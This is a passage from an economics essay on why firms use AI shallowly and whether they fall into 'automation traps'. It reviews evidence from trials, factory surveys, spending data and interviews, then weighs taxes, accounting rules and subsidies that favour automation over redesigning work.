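Most firms that pay for AI buy subscriptions for their employees without automating whole jobs or redesigning work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that AI use was widespread but shallow at most firms and centered on subscriptions. Anthropic and the software company that doubled its output are exceptions.

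These firms are not in an automation trap, because they have hardly automated anything yet. It is harder to find out whether they will end up in one. Firms that adopt AI early already differ from the rest before they buy it, so comparing the two groups later can mislead. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning AI at random. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers many such trials, but they measure how fast or how well individual workers complete a task. Two larger trials come closer to showing how firms organise work.

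### Licences for employees and examples for founders

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a trial in which Microsoft and 66 large firms gave individual employees an AI assistant between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of the 7,137 office workers in the trial received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Microsoft asked the firms not to change who had Copilot for six months.

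Workers with Copilot spent less time on email, but the trial found no wider shift in the tasks they did. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers about the first 6,000 workers, reports that Copilot users replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat faster. They used Copilot mostly to summarise meetings, but their time in meetings did not fall as their time on email did. One suggested reason is that summaries make meetings more useful, so people move more work, such as brainstorming, into them.

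The design of the trial may also explain this. An employee can decide alone to write emails faster, but sending one person to a meeting instead of five requires the others to agree. About half of them did not have the tool, which made it hard for teams to reorganise around it. The trial therefore shows what firms gain from handing out licences, which is what most of them do, but is weak evidence of what they would gain from reorganising. It also recorded only how long people spent on things, not the content, so it could not show whether the documents got better. The assistant ran on the models of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less on their own than today's.

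In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups in a three-month online accelerator, a programme that coaches young companies. A randomly chosen group of the startups learned how other firms had reorganised production around AI. The researchers wanted to know whether this would help with what they call the mapping problem, which Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, explains as the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a production process.

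The startups that saw the examples found 44 percent more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. According to Blockchain News, they also earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the other startups and needed 39 percent less capital. The difference in revenue is more convincing than the difference in the number of uses, because founders who have just seen a list of uses may be better at naming them.

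The revenue figure may not describe a typical startup, though, because an average gain of this size could come from a few firms that grew a lot. Suppose nine startups in ten earn $10,000 and the tenth earns $500,000, for an average of $59,000. If the examples double the tenth startup's revenue and do nothing for the others, the average rises to $109,000, or 1.85 times as much.

If the gain is real, many of these startups could have made a profitable change but did not know about it, a lack of knowledge like the one in Milgrom and Roberts's argument about teams and bonuses. Some of them learned of it from only a few case studies. Case studies would not get firms out of an automation trap, because the change would lose money even for a firm that understood it perfectly.

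Startups are also the firms least likely to be trapped, because they have few habits to unlearn and no employees who have spent five years signing drafts. The managers of old steel finishing lines, by contrast, mostly kept their old practices, although they probably knew about the newer ones. Nobody has yet repeated the startup experiment with firms like theirs.

### The productivity J-curve

The data on American factories do include older firms. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to almost a decade of performance figures. AI here means systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as cameras that spot faulty products, rather than generative AI, which came later.

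Researchers found a productivity J-curve, named for the shape of its graph. Productivity falls after a firm adopts a new technology and later rises above its old level. The fall has two explanations. One is that firms move workers to useful tasks that statisticians don't count as output. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes goods worth $20 million a year. It assigns ten of them to clean up its data and rewrite its procedures, and output drops to $18 million. Measured productivity falls 10 percent, but this overstates the real fall because it leaves out the useful work those ten people did. The other explanation is that the new technology disrupts production. In another factory, the new system orders the wrong parts and the line keeps stopping. Output also drops to $18 million, but the stoppages produce nothing useful that the statistics leave out.

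McElheran and colleagues found signs of disruption in factories that adopted AI. These factories had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, while their productivity and profits fell. The increase in half-finished goods is notable because many American factories had spent years copying Toyota's practice of keeping such stocks small.

The size of the loss is uncertain. In a simple comparison, factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (a common yardstick for a sizeable difference) were 1.33 percent less productive. When the researchers used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of AI, the estimated loss was about 44 percent. They caution that this estimate applies only to businesses that could have gone either way on adopting AI, and not to digitally advanced ones that would have adopted it anyway. A factory that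 lost 44 percent of its productivity would not stay in business long, so the larger figure is better evidence that the loss was large for these businesses than of its actual size.

Older factories accounted for much of the loss. About half of their decline was associated with dropping structured management practices, like those used in lean production, that had made them more productive. Perhaps managers expected the new system to do the monitoring, or were too busy installing it to keep up the old routines. In young factories, by contrast, labour productivity grew about 2 percent more between 2017 and 2021 for each standard deviation of AI use. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while manufacturing employment overall fell by 1.5 percent.

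McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI requires "systemic change" and that this creates friction, especially at established firms. The growth figures cover only firms that survived, so the upward part of the J-curve overstates the gains a manager should expect when deciding whether to adopt AI. The researchers also don't know exactly what year each factory adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't show how long the losses last.

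A J-curve alone is not a sign of a trap. The invented firm that switched to redesigned work also went through one, losing money for three and a half years, and at a hurdle rate of 10 percent it was right to switch. A trapped firm facing the same dip would judge the later gains too small or too distant and never start, so it would be missing from any study of firms that adopted. The factory evidence does show that changing costs a lot, and costs older establishments more, which is one of the things a trap requires.

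It is less clear that the factories were redesigning work. A factory that buys robots, cuts staff and drops its management routines might be automating badly. The surveys measured how much AI a factory used and how the factory was managed, but not whether workers could overrule the AI or learned from its errors.

Plant managers' bonuses may be another obstacle. In companies with several factories, those without AI had about 40 percent higher labour productivity if the company used AI elsewhere. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44 percent loss and deserves the same caution. But if the adopting factory bears the losses and its sister factories get much of the gain, a manager whose bonus depends on that one factory has good reason to refuse AI. The company would then be passing up a profit because of how it pays its managers, which it could change.

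### Hiring at firms that spend heavily on AI

HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* reports that, in a study of nearly 22,000 American companies, white-collar employment grew by 10.2 percent at the heaviest users of AI. This growth may mean that these firms are redesigning work instead of cutting it.

The figure comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026). Two of them work at Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills and can see what they pay AI suppliers. The third works at Revelio Labs, which estimates employment from online professional profiles. The paper counts a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. It compares adopters with firms that had not yet adopted but later did, rather than with firms that never adopted, because those were growing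 more slowly from the start.

Only 1,664 of the 21,559 firms are in the group that grew. They had 27 employees on average, so a 10.2 percent increase is about three people. The table compares them with the firms that spent less on AI per employee.

| | Lower AI spending | Higher AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee, first three months | $2.78 | $33.67 |
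| Change in employment, average over two years | −0.6% (indistinguishable from zero) | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level workers' share of employment | −0.5 points | +1.1 points |

The firms with lower spending employ about 17 times as many people in total, and AI had no detectable effect on their headcount. Their share of entry-level workers fell slightly.

Even for the 1,664 small firms, AI may not have caused the growth. Before adoption, they already differed detectably from the later adopters in three of the 11 months that the researchers checked, when chance would produce a difference in about one month in 20. The estimated effect also reaches 32 percent after 18 months and 57 percent after two years, although few firms are in the data for that long. Spending $34 a month per employee seems unlikely to make a firm grow by half. A third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with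 a tenth of the firms that never adopted. A startup that has just raised money tends to buy software and hire people at the same time, so comparing it with a startup that raises money a year later would produce much the same result even if AI had no effect.

Spending has grown since then. The Atlanta Fed (2026) expects firms to spend roughly $2,000 per employee on AI this year, 50 percent more than last year, though spending varies widely between firms. The "high" spending group in the Ramp data started at about $400 a year. These firms were heavy users by the standards of 2023 or 2024, but few of them can have used agents on anything like the scale that Anthropic's employees do.

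Headcount is also a poor guide to how a firm organises work, because a firm that automates may still need more people if its sales grow enough.

### What executives and customers report

Official and private surveys collected by Kharazian and colleagues disagree on how many firms use AI. The Census Bureau found that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used it between December 2025 and May 2026. In a November 2025 survey of American executives, the figure was about 78 percent. The Census Bureau counts each business equally, whatever its size, and most are tiny. In an earlier round, the businesses using AI made up 18 percent of all businesses but employed 32 percent of workers. Executives may also answer yes if anybody in the company uses a chatbot. Neither figure measures whether firms changed who does which tasks.

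The executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues attributed their productivity gains mainly to innovation and higher demand. They expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut more routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to add more technical jobs. This sounds more like growth than a programme of replacing people, though executives' expectations are a weak guide to what they will do in the next recession.

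Shallow adoption may also be a sensible response to costs, because a subscription is cheap and easy to cancel. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, Kellogg and Ramakrishnan urge firms to go beyond automation and develop new products and services, but they advise choosing only a few workflows because each takes a substantial investment. A firm that follows this advice will leave most of its work unchanged for years.

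The most detailed accounts of reorganisation come from *Working with AI*, for which economists at Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) breaks down the uses for which people said whether and where they had seen a benefit. In 55 percent of these uses the company produced more or better output, and in 19 percent it cut costs. Workers benefited directly in only 7 percent, through less tedious work in 6 percent and more time off in 1 percent. The remaining 19 percent presumably includes the uses that had no effect.

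A firm can raise output without redesigning work, as the study of support agents showed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that about half of the uses of AI that raised output only sped up or extended what the company already did, while the other half improved its products or created new ones. Of around 100 programs that staff built themselves, 80 percent automated tasks that people used to do by hand.

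In the interviews, however, the uses that people rated most highly tended to come with larger changes to jobs and workflows. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. A construction company made a change similar to the redesign of the adjusters' office. Its project managers used to phone every site each morning and write up the day's progress for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time discussing more important problems with the clients.

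An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's screens into ten languages, but it gave up the idea because it had no support staff who could help customers in those languages. This is an example of complementarity, since the translation was nearly free but had no value without the support staff.

The link between reorganisation and value is weaker than it looks, because the same people reported both. Executives who have reorganised their departments will want to call the result a success. Companies may also reorganise around uses of the technology that have already proved valuable. To test whether reorganising adds value, researchers would need to pick uses at random and reorganise around those, or at least measure each use's value before anything changed.

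### Less hiring, and fewer reasons to speak up

Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described laying off people whose positions AI had eliminated. Huxiu also reports that five companies dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI, and that nine cut contracts with outside suppliers of software development, customer support or legal work. One financial company dropped more than 100 contractors abroad.

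Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that about a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who left, while most came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff. He points out that nobody objects to a hiring freeze because it needs no announcement or consultation, and he thinks boards should therefore watch it more closely.

A firm can fall into an automation trap this way without anyone deciding to automate. The adjusters' office could lose four people over five years and replace none. Leaving each post empty would look like a small, sensible saving, but the office would end up with six adjusters out of practice and no recruits. Neely describes a company that decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could query the database themselves with AI. Juniors had learned to question the results by writing and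 defending those queries.

A law firm in the study found that AI could write the first draft of certain documents, but worried that junior lawyers who had never written such drafts would not be able to judge them. It now has junior and senior lawyers review and correct the AI's drafts together. This takes senior lawyers' time, and part of the benefit will go to whichever firm employs the juniors in ten years. Nobody has measured whether juniors learn as much this way as they did by writing the drafts themselves.

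Two thirds of Anthropic's customers can be hiring less even though heavy spenders in the Ramp data grow faster, because the two studies make different comparisons. Anthropic's interviewees compared their firms with an imagined version without AI, while Kharazian and colleagues compared real firms with each other. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. The first adopts AI early, and its sales grow so much that it would normally hire 40 people, but it hires 15. The second waits, grows slowly and hires 5. The first firm has cut its hiring by more than half because of AI, yet it ends up about 10 percent larger than the second. Comparisons with an imagined firm can also greatly overstate AI's effect. Six startups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many employees on average, but a startup that had to pay that many people might have chosen to build a smaller business.

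Several interviews describe a conflict like the one among the football makers in Sialkot, where cutters had no reason to tell the owner that a new method worked. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week that AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. An assistant at a law firm, whose letters had become better than his colleagues', refused to share his methods. An expert whom a company had asked to help automate expert work compared the task to building one's own coffin.

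This secrecy makes redesign harder, because the people who know which parts of a job AI can do expect to lose from saying so. One company introduced a tool for checking documents, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut planned hiring by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. The managers had trouble persuading people to do twice the work for the same pay and considered offering gift cards, which are worth much less than the month's earnings that researchers offered workers in Sialkot.

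These figures do not describe American companies in general. Anthropic chose the companies to cover a wide range, from startups to century-old manufacturers, not to be representative. Even with a random sample of 58, the share of companies that hired less would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. All the companies are Anthropic customers, so those that tried Claude and cancelled are missing. Neely calls the result "a signal rather than a census". Anthropic also gains if readers conclude that AI pays off most when companies rebuild their work around it, since a company that has done so will find it hard to stop buying. The anecdotes about hidden time savings and unreadable AI-written emails are more trustworthy in this respect, because they don't help sell the product.

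### What conversations with an AI cannot show

Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index based on how people use Claude. It classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 were augmentation. Companies can connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface. Anthropic's September 2025 report classified 77 percent of that business use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations on its website.

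These numbers don't show that 77 percent of businesses have chosen to automate. A company's software can't easily go back and forth about a draft, so use through a programming interface will look like automation almost by definition. The numbers are also getting old. Anthropic drew the November sample for the index's January report just before releasing its Opus 4.5 model (Anthropic, 2026). Models have since become much better at finishing long tasks alone, which has probably led people to hand over whole tasks more often.

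A more basic problem is that the same conversation can take place in two different firms. In both versions of the adjusters' office, somebody uploads photographs and receives a finished report, so Anthropic would classify both as automation. Conversely, a lone analyst who spends all day refining forecasts with Claude will produce a long record of augmentation, even if she used to have three colleagues.

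Anthropic acknowledges that its tool covers only what happens within conversations, not what people do with the results. Its June report (Anthropic, 2026) adds a survey of users, begun in April, about how AI is changing their work and what they expect from it. This should help, but users often don't know why their firm left a vacancy unfilled or what it would earn if it organised the work differently.

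### Signs that would reveal a trap

If some firms were trapped, otherwise similar firms would form two clusters, one that had automated and one that had redesigned its work, and firms would rarely move between them. If change were only slow, the automated firms would gradually catch up, as General Motors did with Toyota's system. Even two lasting clusters would not prove that firms were trapped, since one group might have better managers.

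A temporary subsidy is a better test. In the worked example, the firm with a skill stock of 0.2 and a hurdle rate of 25 percent did not switch because switching was worth −$1.3 million to it. Suppose a government pays the firm $1.4 million to redesign its work for one year. The firm accepts, and practice raises its workers' skill stock to 0.31 by the end of the year. Continuing is then worth $1.1 million to the firm without further payment, so it keeps the new arrangement. If the redesign threshold had been 0.9 instead of 0.5, the firm would have returned to automation when the year ended.

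A firm that keeps the redesign after the money stops may have been in a trap, or it may have overlooked a good opportunity. To tell which, researchers could give some firms only information about what redesign would earn, as Kim and colleagues did with the startups, and give others the money as well.

| Why the firm is automated | With information only | With information and a one-year payment | After the payment ends |
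|---|---|---|---|
| Automation earns it the most | Stays automated | Redesigns | Returns to automation |
| It has overlooked a better option | Redesigns | Redesigns | Keeps the redesign |
| It is in an automation trap | Stays automated | Redesigns | Keeps the redesign |

A firm whose automation harms only others would behave like the one in the top row, because automation is in fact its most profitable choice. Researchers could identify such a firm only by also measuring the effects on workers, customers and competitors.

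The test would not detect the trap in Banerjee and Wang's city, where a firm that rebuilds its team loses money as long as most other firms stay automated. Paying one firm to rebuild would have no lasting effect. To detect the trap, researchers would have to pay more than half the firms in some cities and none in others, which would be far more expensive.

None of these studies looked for these signs. Microsoft's trial assigned the assistant to individuals rather than firms, and it lasted six months, too short for skills to grow or decay much. The startups had no earlier automation to move away from. McElheran and colleagues followed factories long enough to see early losses and some recovery, but nobody gave those factories a temporary push. Espinal Maya's Colombian data cover only one period.

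The Sialkot experiment comes closest to this test because it tested a one-off payment, but the payment worked by changing what workers told the owner, not by building their skills. Governments that already subsidise training could run the test at modest extra cost. If they have more applicants than they can fund, they could choose by lottery and check three years later which firms still work the new way.

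## Taxes, accounting rules and public support for work redesign

Each loss adjuster costs the office $80,000 a year but takes home much less. If taxes add more to the cost of people than to the cost of software, the office may automate when it would otherwise have redesigned the work. A newly founded office would pay the same taxes, so taxes alone do not put a firm in an automation trap. They can still make every firm automate more than is good for everyone concerned.

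### Taxes on people and on software

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that in the 2010s American taxes took about 25.5 percent of what employers spent on labour, but only about 10 percent of the return on equipment and software. The rate on equipment and software had been about 20 percent in 2000, and fell to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

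The labour figure compares what a worker costs the firm with what the worker receives. It combines the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent for people below the top 5 percent of earners. It also includes part of the cost of health insurance and pensions as a tax, because workers value a dollar spent on such benefits at about 65 cents. Counting the public benefits that people may lose when they take a job would raise the rate to 33.5 percent.

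The estimate for capital starts with what a new machine or program must earn, after depreciation, to give investors the return they want. The effective tax rate is the share of those earnings that goes to tax. It depends on corporate tax, investors' taxes on dividends and interest, and how soon the firm can deduct the purchase from its taxable income. Faster deductions account for about half of the fall in the rate between 2000 and the 2010s.

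A firm pays labour tax on the whole wage, whereas the capital rate applies only to the investors' return, which is a small part of what software costs each year. Suppose a person would do a job for $60,000 a year after tax, and software could do it for the same amount if there were no taxes. The software's annual cost consists of $52,000 in lost value and the $8,000 return that investors want, which is 4 percent of the $200,000 purchase price.

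| | Worker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost without taxes | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Part of the cost that the tax applies to | $60,000 | $8,000 |
| Effective tax rate | 25.5% | 10% |
| Yearly cost with taxes | $80,500 | $60,900 |

At these rates the firm would choose software even if it cost $75,000 a year before tax, although a person would do the work for $60,000. The true waste is less than $15,000, because the price of software includes taxes on the wages of the people who wrote it. For example, if half of the $52,000 goes to developers' pay, that half includes about $6,600 of tax. The bias toward software shrinks as wages make up more of its price.

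In the adjusters' office, keeping four more people costs $320,000 a year, of which about $82,000 is tax. To make redesign profitable, insurers would have to pay $3,200 more for each report, or about $2,400 more if there were no tax. Taxes therefore determine whether redesign is profitable only if the extra amount insurers would pay falls between those two figures. The range is narrower if part of the tax saving would go to workers instead of employers.

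### What changed in 2025

Under the 2017 tax reform, firms could at first deduct the full price of equipment and purchased software immediately. The immediately deductible share then fell in steps to 40 percent in 2025 and would have reached zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored the full deduction permanently. It also let firms immediately deduct the cost of research and of software they develop themselves, instead of spreading the deduction over five years.

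The table gives estimates for corporations from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The last column shows the change in the yearly cost of using each asset, including its loss of value.

| | Effective tax rate before | Effective tax rate after | Change in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | −2.5% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
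| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
| Skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

(The levels are not comparable with those of Acemoglu and colleagues, who used the taxes firms actually paid rather than the rates set in law.)

The law nearly eliminated the tax on returns from software, but software became less than 2 percent cheaper to use, because ready-made software loses value so quickly that most of its yearly cost comes from replacing it. A saving that small will rarely be the reason a firm replaces a person.

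An immediate deduction is also worth less than it seems because it affects only the timing of the tax saving. A corporation that spends $200,000 on software saves $42,000 in tax at the 21 percent rate, whether it deducts the cost immediately or over five years. Getting the whole saving now is worth about $3,800 more at an interest rate of 5 percent, and about $9,600 more at a hurdle rate of 15 percent. The tax break therefore appeals most to firms with high hurdle rates, which are also the firms most likely to turn down a slow investment in skill.

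Firms could already deduct the wages of workers in training immediately, so before 2025 corporate tax treated training better than software. The new law mostly removed that advantage. The remaining bias comes from taxes on employing people in general, not from any special penalty on retraining them.

Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, argues that the tax code favours buying machines over training the people who will work with them. The argument is most convincing for training that prepares someone for a different occupation, because when an employer pays for such a course, the cost above a yearly limit can count as the employee's taxable income. This limit could affect a support agent retraining as an accountant, but not an adjuster practising on site.

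### Whether the tax code causes too much automation

Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, argues that the tax code does not favour automation, because firms can deduct all their wages but must spread the cost of most long-lived assets over time. This is correct for a company's own tax bill but leaves out the payroll and income taxes that make workers more expensive. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* counts those taxes and puts the top federal rate at about 40 percent for both labour and capital. But equal rates would not raise a firm's costs equally. In the example, a 40 percent tax on the investors' return would add only $5,300 to the yearly cost of the software.

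Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 27 percent on capital and 18 percent on labour. With these rates, employment would rise by 4 percent and firms would automate about 4 percent fewer tasks. The welfare gain would be small, equal to 0.38 percent of consumption. Correcting taxes changes welfare much less than it changes employment, unless the taxes start out very far from the best rates.

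The result depends on how strongly saving and investment respond to capital taxes. The calculation assumes that a 1 percent increase in what investors keep raises the supply of capital by 0.65 percent. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cites estimates of 6 to 14 percent from an earlier tax break. Another commentator, Lawrence Katz, adds that capital can move abroad. If either is right, a high capital tax would do more damage than the model implies.

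Evidence on past tax breaks is mixed. Counties that benefited more from faster deductions gained about 2 percent in employment, with no change in wages. Another study that Zwick cites found that firms buying more equipment because of such deductions hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Tax breaks for equipment may therefore affect which workers have jobs more than the total number employed.

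### Software is an asset in the accounts and training is not

Company accounts follow different rules from tax returns. Under American and international accounting rules, a firm that buys software for several years' use normally records it as an asset and spreads the cost over those years. But it must deduct the cost of training from profit at once, even if the training is for that same software. The international rule is based on the idea that a firm has too little control over its employees' skills to count them as an asset, since employees can leave.

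Suppose a division expects a profit of $10 million and has $1 million to spend. If it buys software that lasts five years, it reports a profit of $9.8 million this year. If it spends the money on training, it reports $9 million. The cash cost is the same, and so is the total charge over five years. But a manager who gets a bonus for any profit above $9.5 million will get it only by buying the software.

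In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, about 80 percent of some 400 American financial executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Training is a similar expense, so managers probably treat it the same way, though the survey is only indirect evidence of this.

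The accounting difference matters less for AI than for older software, because most firms rent AI by subscription and deduct the fees from profit as they pay them, as they do wages. A firm can often spread the cost of connecting a rented system to its existing systems over several years, but not the cost of teaching people to work with it.

Letting firms record training as an asset would make some accounts misleading. A call centre that loses 60 percent of its agents a year would soon be counting the skills of people who had left. It would be simpler for firms to report training costs separately and exclude them from the profit figure that determines bonuses. Owners can do this without a change in the law, so a firm that under-invests because training costs reduce bonuses is making a mistake it can correct.

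### Singapore's grants for job redesign

Singapore has paid firms to redesign jobs. One grant from Workforce Singapore, a government agency, covered up to 70 percent of the fee for an approved job redesign consultant, up to S$30,000 per firm. The agency's Career Conversion Programmes also reimburse employers for part of an employee's salary, typically up to 70 percent with a monthly cap, while the employee trains for a new or redesigned job. The share is higher for older workers and the long-term unemployed.

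The consultant's advice helps a firm that doesn't know what to change, but a trapped firm may know exactly that and still lose money while its people learn, so salary support is closer to what it needs. If the adjusters' office sent its six remaining adjusters back on site for half their working time over six months, it would pay them $120,000 for those hours. Salary support at 70 percent would cover $84,000 of that, before any cap, while a grant for consultants would cover none.

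The number of firms that take such grants is a poor measure of whether the grants work, because firms that had already decided to redesign have a strong incentive to apply. A subsidised consultant may also recommend an arrangement in which fewer people work and they exercise less judgement. To find out what the grants achieved, the agency would have to check later who makes the decisions in the redesigned jobs and whether the firms kept the new arrangements.

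### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each model of excessive automation has its own remedy, and a remedy for one problem can be useless or harmful for another.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | How long it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Espinal Maya: improve skills and work design together | Workers lack the skill that would make redesign pay | Until the firm is past the threshold |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas: tax each automated task | Firms ignore the sales that their layoffs cost other firms | As long as displaced workers' spending is missing |
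| Banerjee and Wang: make automated firms pay firms with full teams | No firm gains by rebuilding its team alone | Until teams are restored |
| Afrouzi and colleagues: tax profits from automation and subsidise the creation of new tasks | Firms ignore how much people learn from the tasks left to them | Permanently |
| Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson: steer research and public purchasing | Developers build too few tools that make workers' expertise more valuable | Until such tools are competitive |

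Espinal Maya suggests three ways to get a firm out of the trap: public investment in education, a subsidy for better work design, or a legal minimum standard of design. Combining them should work best, because skilled workers gain little from a workplace that ignores their judgement. But one measure may be enough. In the worked example, the firm with a hurdle rate of 25 percent refuses to switch at a skill stock of 0.20. Training that raised the skill stock to 0.26 would make switching profitable without a design subsidy.

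A legal minimum is riskier than a temporary subsidy. If the redesign threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a firm would return to automation once a subsidy ended, but a legal minimum would keep it losing at least $1 million a year. The proposal is easier to defend where it protects workers directly, for instance by letting them appeal when an AI system assigns their tasks or rates their performance.

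Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would set the automation tax equal to the sales that other firms lose when a firm automates. In the sector with ten firms, a firm that automates gains 25 and costs the other nine a total of 45. With a tax of 45, it would lose 20 by automating, so it would keep its workers. A 50 percent tax on profits would cut the gain to 12.5, so the firm would still automate. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs but would not change the firm's gain from replacing them. The government could spend the revenue from the automation tax on retraining, and could lower the tax as displaced workers found better jobs.

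A tax at the right level would not stop automation that benefits the firms as a group. If AI became so cheap that each firm saved 80 by automating, each would gain 75 after its own lost sales and 30 after the tax, so it would still automate. A tax of 80 would prevent this, even though all ten firms would be better off if they all automated. The government therefore needs a good estimate of how much spending disappears when firms automate. If other people's spending replaces what is lost, the right tax for this purpose is zero.

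The transfer that Banerjee and Wang propose costs the government nothing. In a fully automated city of 100 firms, the first firm to rebuild its team would lose 1.2, so a payment of just over 0.012 from each of the other 99 would make rebuilding worthwhile. As more firms rebuilt, sales would rise and the required payments would shrink. Banerjee and Wang compare the transfer to rules in California and China under which carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. But if too few teams are left to repay the cost of recruiting and training new ones, the best policy in their model is to let automation continue.

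Electric cars are also much easier to count than teams. A carmaker has to sell a car to get its credit, but a firm could collect the payment by employing specialists who have little to do or by giving its remaining staff new job titles.

In the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, a general tax on AI would be a mistake because managers use the same technology to create the new tasks from which beginners learn. An accounting firm might use one AI subscription both to do its juniors' bookkeeping and to help a partner develop a new service. A tax on the subscription would discourage both uses. Afrouzi and colleagues would instead tax the profits from the first use and subsidise spending on the second, at the same rate. In practice, the firm gets one invoice for both uses and would have an incentive to report as much of its use as possible as development.

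Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to change which tools are on sale. Governments could fund research into AI that extends workers' expertise, and buy such tools for schools and hospitals, where public money already pays for much of the work. An extension of the tax model by Acemoglu and colleagues supports this approach. If developers have spent years improving automation, equal taxes will not make the neglected alternatives competitive, just as a carbon tax alone may not be enough when clean technology is far behind. The government may fund the wrong research, but it would lose only the grant, whereas a badly designed tax affects every firm that pays it.

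### The difficulty of taxing automation

The drafting system is the same in both versions of the adjusters' office, so a tax inspector could not tell from the purchase whether the firm was automating or redesigning. The inspector could not tell from later changes in staffing either, because a firm may cut staff after losing a customer or add staff while automating. Katz raises both problems and expects firms to relabel their investments to avoid the tax. Zwick notes that companies already do this with ordinary deductions, with consultants helping them reclassify parts of new buildings as short-lived equipment.

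Acemoglu and colleagues try to protect useful automation by taxing only tasks in which people still have an advantage over machines. They estimate that an automation tax of about 10 percent would raise employment by 1.1 percent and reduce output by only 0.1 percent. Firms would still automate any task where a machine cut costs by more than the tax. In theory, this is a good answer to Muresianu, who compares AI taxes to a tax on railways in the nineteenth century. In practice, tax officials would have to know in which tasks people still have an advantage.

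They would also have to predict the effects of automation. Katz suggests that driverless lorries might save little on existing routes but make long-distance transport cheap enough to create new markets and local delivery jobs. He also cites French research in which automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition. A tax on automation meant to protect jobs in such an industry could therefore eliminate them.

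Most American proposals avoid the problem by taxing AI or equipment in general. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to end full deductions for equipment and tax automating technology, while Senator Mark Kelly proposes a fund paid for by the AI industry. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the economist Simon Johnson says it is sensible to consider a tax on computing power as a way to slow automation. Such taxes are easier to collect, but they apply both when an adjuster uses AI to study a crack and when a firm uses it to replace her. ITEP (2026), a tax research group, does not endorse any single AI tax and offers Congress several options, including higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations. These higher taxes would share the gains more widely without requiring anyone to classify technologies, but they would give firms little direct reason to organise work differently.

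Lower taxes on wages would give firms a reason to employ people without requiring the government to classify any technology. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government about $163,000 for each additional job. Spending the same money on payroll tax cuts would have cost about $46,000 per job and slightly reduced automation. The government would still have to replace the lost revenue. Lower payroll taxes would also not improve workers' skills, so insurance adjusters who had spent five years signing drafts would be cheaper to employ but no better at inspecting buildings.
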